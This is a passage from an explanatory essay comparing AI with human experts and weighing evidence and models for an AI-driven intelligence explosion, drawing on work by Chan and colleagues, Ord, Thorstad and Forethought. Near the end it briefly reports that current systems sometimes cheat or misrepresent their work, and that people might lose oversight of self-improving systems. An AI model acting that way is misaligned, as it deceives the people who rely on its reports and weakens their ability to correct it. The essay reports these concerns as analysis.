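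There may also be a human proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft without AI and had shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If the draft is correct, at least one person could prove the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's contribution puts Claude level with the very best mathematicians on this problem rather than beyond them.

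### Persuasion and unfamiliar games

AI has also outdone experts at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But a persuasive speaker can be wrong, and someone who can win over a stranger may still be bad at keeping a colleague's trust for years.

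On some tests, an AI's score depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. People can solve every game, though not every person can necessarily solve them all. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%.

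In September the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available as it plays.

The first score is better for comparing one model with another, but it isn't obvious which is better for comparing a model with people. People remember what happened a few moves ago without help, while a model depends on software to keep that information available, and poorly designed software could hide an ability the model has. But the more the software is designed around a particular kind of task, the more the score reflects the intelligence of the software's designers. A fair test would finalize the software first, then give the model kinds of game that those designers had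 never seen.

### Research, jobs and physical work

AI does worse when success depends on an expert's judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. Kirgis's team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

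This compares AI with specialists on their own subject, a far higher standard than AGI requires. There are also only two cases, the models are no longer the newest, and the authors may have favoured their own approach. But the results suggest that an agent can carry out every technical step of a project and still produce research that experts don't want.

Most people would also beat present systems at learning on the job. After three months, a new bookkeeper knows which clients pay late and which of her manager's instructions to take literally. A released model normally stays fixed, so a chatbot can keep what it learns only in notes. OpenAI got around this in its work on Navier-Stokes by replacing the agents' model partway through with a version that had received more training, but a small accounting firm can't do that whenever a client changes its invoices.

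AI systems that do very difficult work can also fail at simple parts of it. According to Outlook India, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that general-purpose systems still give false information and make basic errors in projects with many steps.

In physical work, machines do best when engineers design them for one job. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its journeys with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. But the human drivers included people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Waymo chose and mapped the areas where its cars drove. Claude Sonnet 4.5's two-minute horizon for making coffee suggests that a general-purpose model does much worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. No single machine can yet both drive and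 make coffee well, though many people can without special training.

### Two explanations for the gaps

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued in November that AI no longer lacks intelligence. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Wang says these problems take more intellectual ability than most people's daily work does. AI still couldn't do that work, because it lacked specialised knowledge, context and practical skill. Developers spent two years working on these weaknesses, and AI became good at programming and computer security.

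Wang expects this to happen again on a larger scale. He regards the Riemann hypothesis as perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem people have devised. If AI can solve it, he argues, the remaining gaps in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he presumably means connecting models to the data and tools they need. He thinks AI will probably outperform the best people by a wide margin in nearly every field once developers have closed these gaps.

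The argument assumes that problems can be ranked by how much intelligence they require, so that whoever can solve the hardest can solve the rest. This is close to the linear model that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. A brilliant number theorist may be hopeless at running a restaurant, and more facts about restaurants might not help her. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

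The other explanation is that AI succeeds where training by trial and error works best, which is where results are easy to check or measure. Wang's examples fit this explanation as well as they fit his, because a program can usually test whether code works or whether an attack has broken into a computer.

Mathematicians' complaints about AI's writing also fit, because a computer can reject a false step in a proof but can't easily check whether a reader will follow the explanation. In August, Alpöge used Claude to solve a problem about six-dimensional spheres that had been open since 1947. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that several experts think the proof is probably right, but he quotes the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid calling the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge blames himself for the poor writing. Buckmaster described one of his own AI-assisted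 papers as "AI slop".

This explanation can also apply to persuasion. No program can prove that a speech is convincing, but researchers can count how many listeners change their minds or give money, and a developer could train a model on those counts. The explanation works as long as somebody can measure good results quickly and often, even if nobody can prove them.

The two explanations predict different things about the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Suppose researchers gave such agents everything a new doctoral student gets, including the laboratory's notes, its data and a year of experiments. If Wang is right, experts should soon accept the agents' papers at least as often as the student's, even if nobody had trained the agents on experts' verdicts. If the checking explanation is right, the agents' engineering should keep improving while experts go on rejecting much of their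 research.

The two views also lead to different predictions about whole fields. Wang's view implies that AI's lead will spread to history, management and teaching soon after it gets the right information and tools. On the other view, AI will pull further ahead in mathematics and programming but be held back in those other fields because its work there is hard to grade. NDTV reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two. He says AI is already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but can lack common sense, and he expects its strategic thinking to improve if people give it tasks such as running a company. Profits can be used to grade that task, although they take time to appear and also depend on factors other than the AI's decisions.

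So far the evidence fits the second explanation somewhat better, because AI's clearest victories over experts have all come where success is easy to measure. However, this pattern may arise partly because victories are easier to recognize in those areas. If an AI system wrote better history than any historian, no test score would show it, and historians might disagree about it for years. Historians could test this by judging new work by AI and by leading colleagues without knowing which was which.

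## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

AI research looks like the kind of work at which AI improves fastest. Almost all of it happens on computers, and researchers can often measure whether a change made a model better. If AI systems did this work well, they could help build better systems, which would be even better at AI research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and a strong enough version would be the intelligence explosion that Good predicted.

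In September 2026, more than 20 researchers reviewed the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

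### How the loop would work

AI could improve itself through better chips or better software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and methods used to build a model. Chips are the slower route because factories need time to produce a new design. With software, a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many artificial researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

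The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than present models do. It also doesn't account for how well 20 million researchers could share the work, and many of them would probably pursue the same ideas.

### A simple model of the loop

Economists have a standard way to model how research adds to knowledge, and several groups have applied it to AI. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mention that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has become about 700 times cheaper in seven years. By that measure *A* has risen 700-fold. The model says that

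$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1-b}\,E^{k}$$

The left side is how fast the software improves, *E* is the amount of research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *k* measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If *k* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If *k* is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0, the same team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If *b* is 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles in quality.

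While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it, *E* would be proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of *A* would then multiply its growth rate by 2^*k*, because there would be more researchers, and divide it by 2^*b*, because the remaining ideas would be harder. Progress would speed up if *k* were larger than *b*, that is, if the ratio *r* = *k*/*b* were more than 1.

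The table shows what happens if *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 39 months | 15.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better, and a modest difference in *r* determines whether they take three years or fifteen. If *r* is 1.2, the model predicts infinitely good software after about 3.9 years. No one expects that, because physics and mathematics limit how efficient a program can be. At some point *r* must therefore fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

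In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that the model describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion. More efficient software gives a company more artificial researchers, but it doesn't make any of them cleverer. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence whenever that was more useful.

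### Estimates of *r*

When software and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate it from past progress, when people did the research. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three fields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who had published a paper in the field. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last range lies entirely above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise.

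Chan and colleagues average the estimates and get a *k* of 1.40 and a *b* of 1.01. Each doubling would then take 24% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, software would be improving ten times as fast as it is now after about 17 months.

This result is sensitive to its inputs. By the GPT-2 measure, software has doubled about every nine months, and starting from that rate would stretch the 17 months to nearly three years. A *k* of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that it makes progress at most twice as fast. With *k* at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

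The five-week figure covers only software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation study by Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power. If that is right and the chip supply stayed fixed, software that improved ten times as fast would make AI overall improve about five times as fast.

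Chan and colleagues give reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some gains credited to better software may have depended on bigger computers. In a loop with a fixed number of chips, *r* would then be lower than the historical estimates. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made to models after the first stage of training. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers, although many mediocre researchers may never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would.

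Finally, economists have tested this kind of model on growth of a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would be many times faster. The evidence makes an *r* above 1 quite plausible, but it can't rule out a feedback loop that fades.

### When ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but objects to the claim that their intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches 1,000 times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

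Thorstad says a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth in the past is not enough. A 1960 study found that the growth of the world's population had been speeding up, and that if the pattern continued, the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

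He also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues reported in 2020 that companies needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep computer chips improving at the same rate.

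The growth model already allows for this, since *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress can still accelerate if research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If the capacity of Bloom's chips doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an *r* of roughly 5. If the chips had done the research, effort would have grown about three-million-fold instead of 18-fold, and progress would have accelerated greatly.

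This comparison is biased toward the loop continuing, because Bloom and his colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as researchers, and *r* would be lower for researchers alone. But it shows that declining research productivity alone is no reason to expect the loop to fade. Research effort can't grow as fast as the technology when people do the work, but in AI research it might, if AI does the work.

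Thorstad's demand for evidence has more force against some forecasts than others. Nobody has good grounds to predict that *r* will stay above 1 while AI becomes thousands of times more intelligent, and it is unclear whether that phrase means anything. Thorstad himself asks what it could mean to say that machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years. Predicting a tenfold speed-up for a year or two is a much weaker claim, but such a speed-up would still be an explosion in the sense that Chan and colleagues use.

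François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems progress linearly. His main example was science, in which each discovery helps with later ones. He thought scientific progress had been roughly steady even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. He expected self-improving AI to run into similar bottlenecks.

But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which improve steadily in Elo rating. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds. Scientific progress has no natural unit either, so Chollet's claim is hard to test.

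Science also lacks an important part of the loop, since a discovery in physics doesn't make physicists think faster. The number of scientists grew because governments and companies trained and paid more of them. Chollet's point about bottlenecks is stronger, because faster thinking doesn't speed up everything research requires.

### Sharing the chips

Millions of artificial researchers would still have to test their ideas, and they would have to do so on the company's existing chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an argument that economists make with a standard formula. With equal weight on each input, it is

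$$S = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *S* is the speed of software progress compared with now, *C* is the computing power available for experiments, and *L* is the amount of research labour. All three start at 1. The number ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, progress requires both inputs, just as a kitchen requires both cooks and ovens. If ρ is −0.2 and *C* stays at 1, increasing *L* changes *S* as follows.

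| Research labour | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 10 times |
| 1 million times as much | 24 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times |

Forethought therefore puts the limit in this case at about 30 times. The limit depends heavily on ρ, and is less than 6 times at −0.4 and only 2 times at −1. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of how far insight can replace experiments in AI research.

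Better software might loosen the limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that this depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a company has enough compute for 20 experiments, each 5% of the size of its next big training run, and then makes its software twice as efficient. If experiments of the old size are still informative, it can now run 40. But the efficiency gain also makes the next big run twice as large in effect, and if experiments have to be 5% of that, the company can still run only 20.

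Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in this way. They don't know whether experiments do have to. Some methods work only in large models, so a small test can mislead. Yet scaling laws let researchers predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and cleverer researchers might find better ways to make such predictions.

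Chan and colleagues expect a shortage of human text to hold back AI research less than most other fields, because an agent can change a program, run it and learn from the result. In biology the agent may have to wait for cells to grow.

### Time and missing skills

A leading company's training run can take three months or more. Suppose each new model is 50% better than the last and takes three months of research and three months of training. Software would then improve 2.25-fold in a year. If AI cut the research time to nothing, a new model would appear every three months, and software would improve about fivefold in a year. Progress would be twice as fast, but companies could speed it up further only by shortening the training or making each new model a bigger advance.

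The standard mathematical model treats improvement as continuous, but each round of improvement takes some time. Ord shows that if that time can't shrink towards zero, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. It could still grow faster than exponentially for a while. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the work, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

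Companies can avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model, for example through further training by trial and error, or by using better methods to reach a given standard with a shorter run. An agent might need only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools. But that software is only a small part of what makes the agent good at research, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

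Gaps in AI's skills would also slow research. By Amdahl's law, if people still had to do 10% of the work at their usual speed, research as a whole could go at most ten times as fast. Tom Davidson and his colleagues showed in 2026 that an explosion is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough in both software and hardware. Their result is mathematical, and nobody has good data on which tasks will remain or how much they will slow research.

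### How much of the work AI does now

The leaders of some AI companies say the intelligence explosion has begun. The Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Sam Altman as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and cites a similar claim by Elon Musk. It adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. The table gives more specific evidence, much of it from the companies themselves.

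| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the code Anthropic approves | low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Rise in research productivity per point on the Epoch index | about 9% | Cunningham and colleagues, from reports of how much AI helps engineers |

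"Leads" means that Claude completes the work with only high-level supervision. This share has grown very fast, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead, so the actual speedup could be higher. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace, and METR's later estimate of about twice the earlier pace is too uncertain to show that this has changed.

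OpenAI said in September that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the September paper, reports the company's claim that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But in October, OpenAI's agents failed at most tasks of four to eight hours. Both can be true if the company gives its agents long tasks of the kinds they are good at, but agents that succeed only at selected tasks are a long way from running a research programme.

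Chan and colleagues mention more impressive results, including AI systems that found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. They also say current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the loop to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since companies released coding agents. The best models gain about 14 points a year, so 9% per point compounds to a 3.3-fold increase in productivity over a year, while 15% compounds to a 7.1-fold increase. The loop is therefore well short of sustaining itself,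 though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

The 9% could easily be wrong, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but if the same bias persists, the loop is weaker than the estimate suggests. Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that AI is improving much more slowly at real research than on tests. If he is right, the loop is weaker still.

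AI can therefore speed up a company's progress without causing an intelligence explosion. If AI doubles the pace once and the pace then stays there, a year's progress takes six months, which is a big but limited change. A pace that kept rising while spending on people and chips stayed flat would suggest an explosion. No company has reported that, and it would be hard to observe now because spending is rising so quickly.

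### What the September paper concludes

Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution has not reached the level an intelligence explosion requires, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They say some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that METR's time horizons will keep doubling about every three months, and they have the same weaknesses as the time horizons.

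The paper claims that an explosion is possible and that preliminary evidence supports a "coherent pathway" to one. It doesn't give a probability, which seems right because its argument depends on an *r* that may be below 1 and on bottlenecks that no one has measured.

Its main concern is what would happen if the pathway proved real. An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures years sooner, but AI could also invent threats faster than people can build defences. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. People might also lose the skills and opportunities to oversee systems that build their own successors, and a state or company far ahead of the others could escape the usual checks on its power.

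Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide their computing power between experiments and artificial researchers. Those figures would also help settle the scientific question, because outsiders can't estimate *r* or ρ well without them. Chan and colleagues also recommend that governments develop ways to slow AI's self-improvement and prepare emergency plans before it starts, because there may be no time afterwards.

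### Surpassing people without an explosion

AI can surpass people even if its self-improvement slows down. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes 1,000 times better in about 15 years. That example assumes a fixed supply of chips, so any growth in computing power would add to that gain.

Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement as only one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are making AGI systems larger, finding a new approach to AI, and combining agents into groups. They calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would grow 10-billion-fold in a decade, enough to run more copies of each current AI system than there are people alive. If spending on chips stopped growing now but the other trends continued, effective compute would still grow more than three-million-fold over the decade.

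Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the amount of intellectual work AI can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. It forecasts that this growth will produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, even on conservative assumptions. That forecast may be too confident, because much technological progress depends on slow experiments and construction.

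Go is a small example of machines overtaking people without an intelligence explosion. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky observed that Go programs had improved very quickly without anything he would call a self-improving AI. People designed AlphaGo Zero, which got better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs.

Thorstad's argument is compatible with all this. He denies that machines will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, but a machine could outperform the best person in every field with a much smaller lead. Slower progress would mainly delay this and give people more time to prepare.

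An explosion also might not make AI better than people in every field. Cunningham and colleagues say AI might improve very rapidly at narrow capabilities, such as making training more efficient, but much less at the broad ones that most work requires. Ord similarly doubts that current methods would work on tasks where no program can grade the answers, even with unlimited effective compute.
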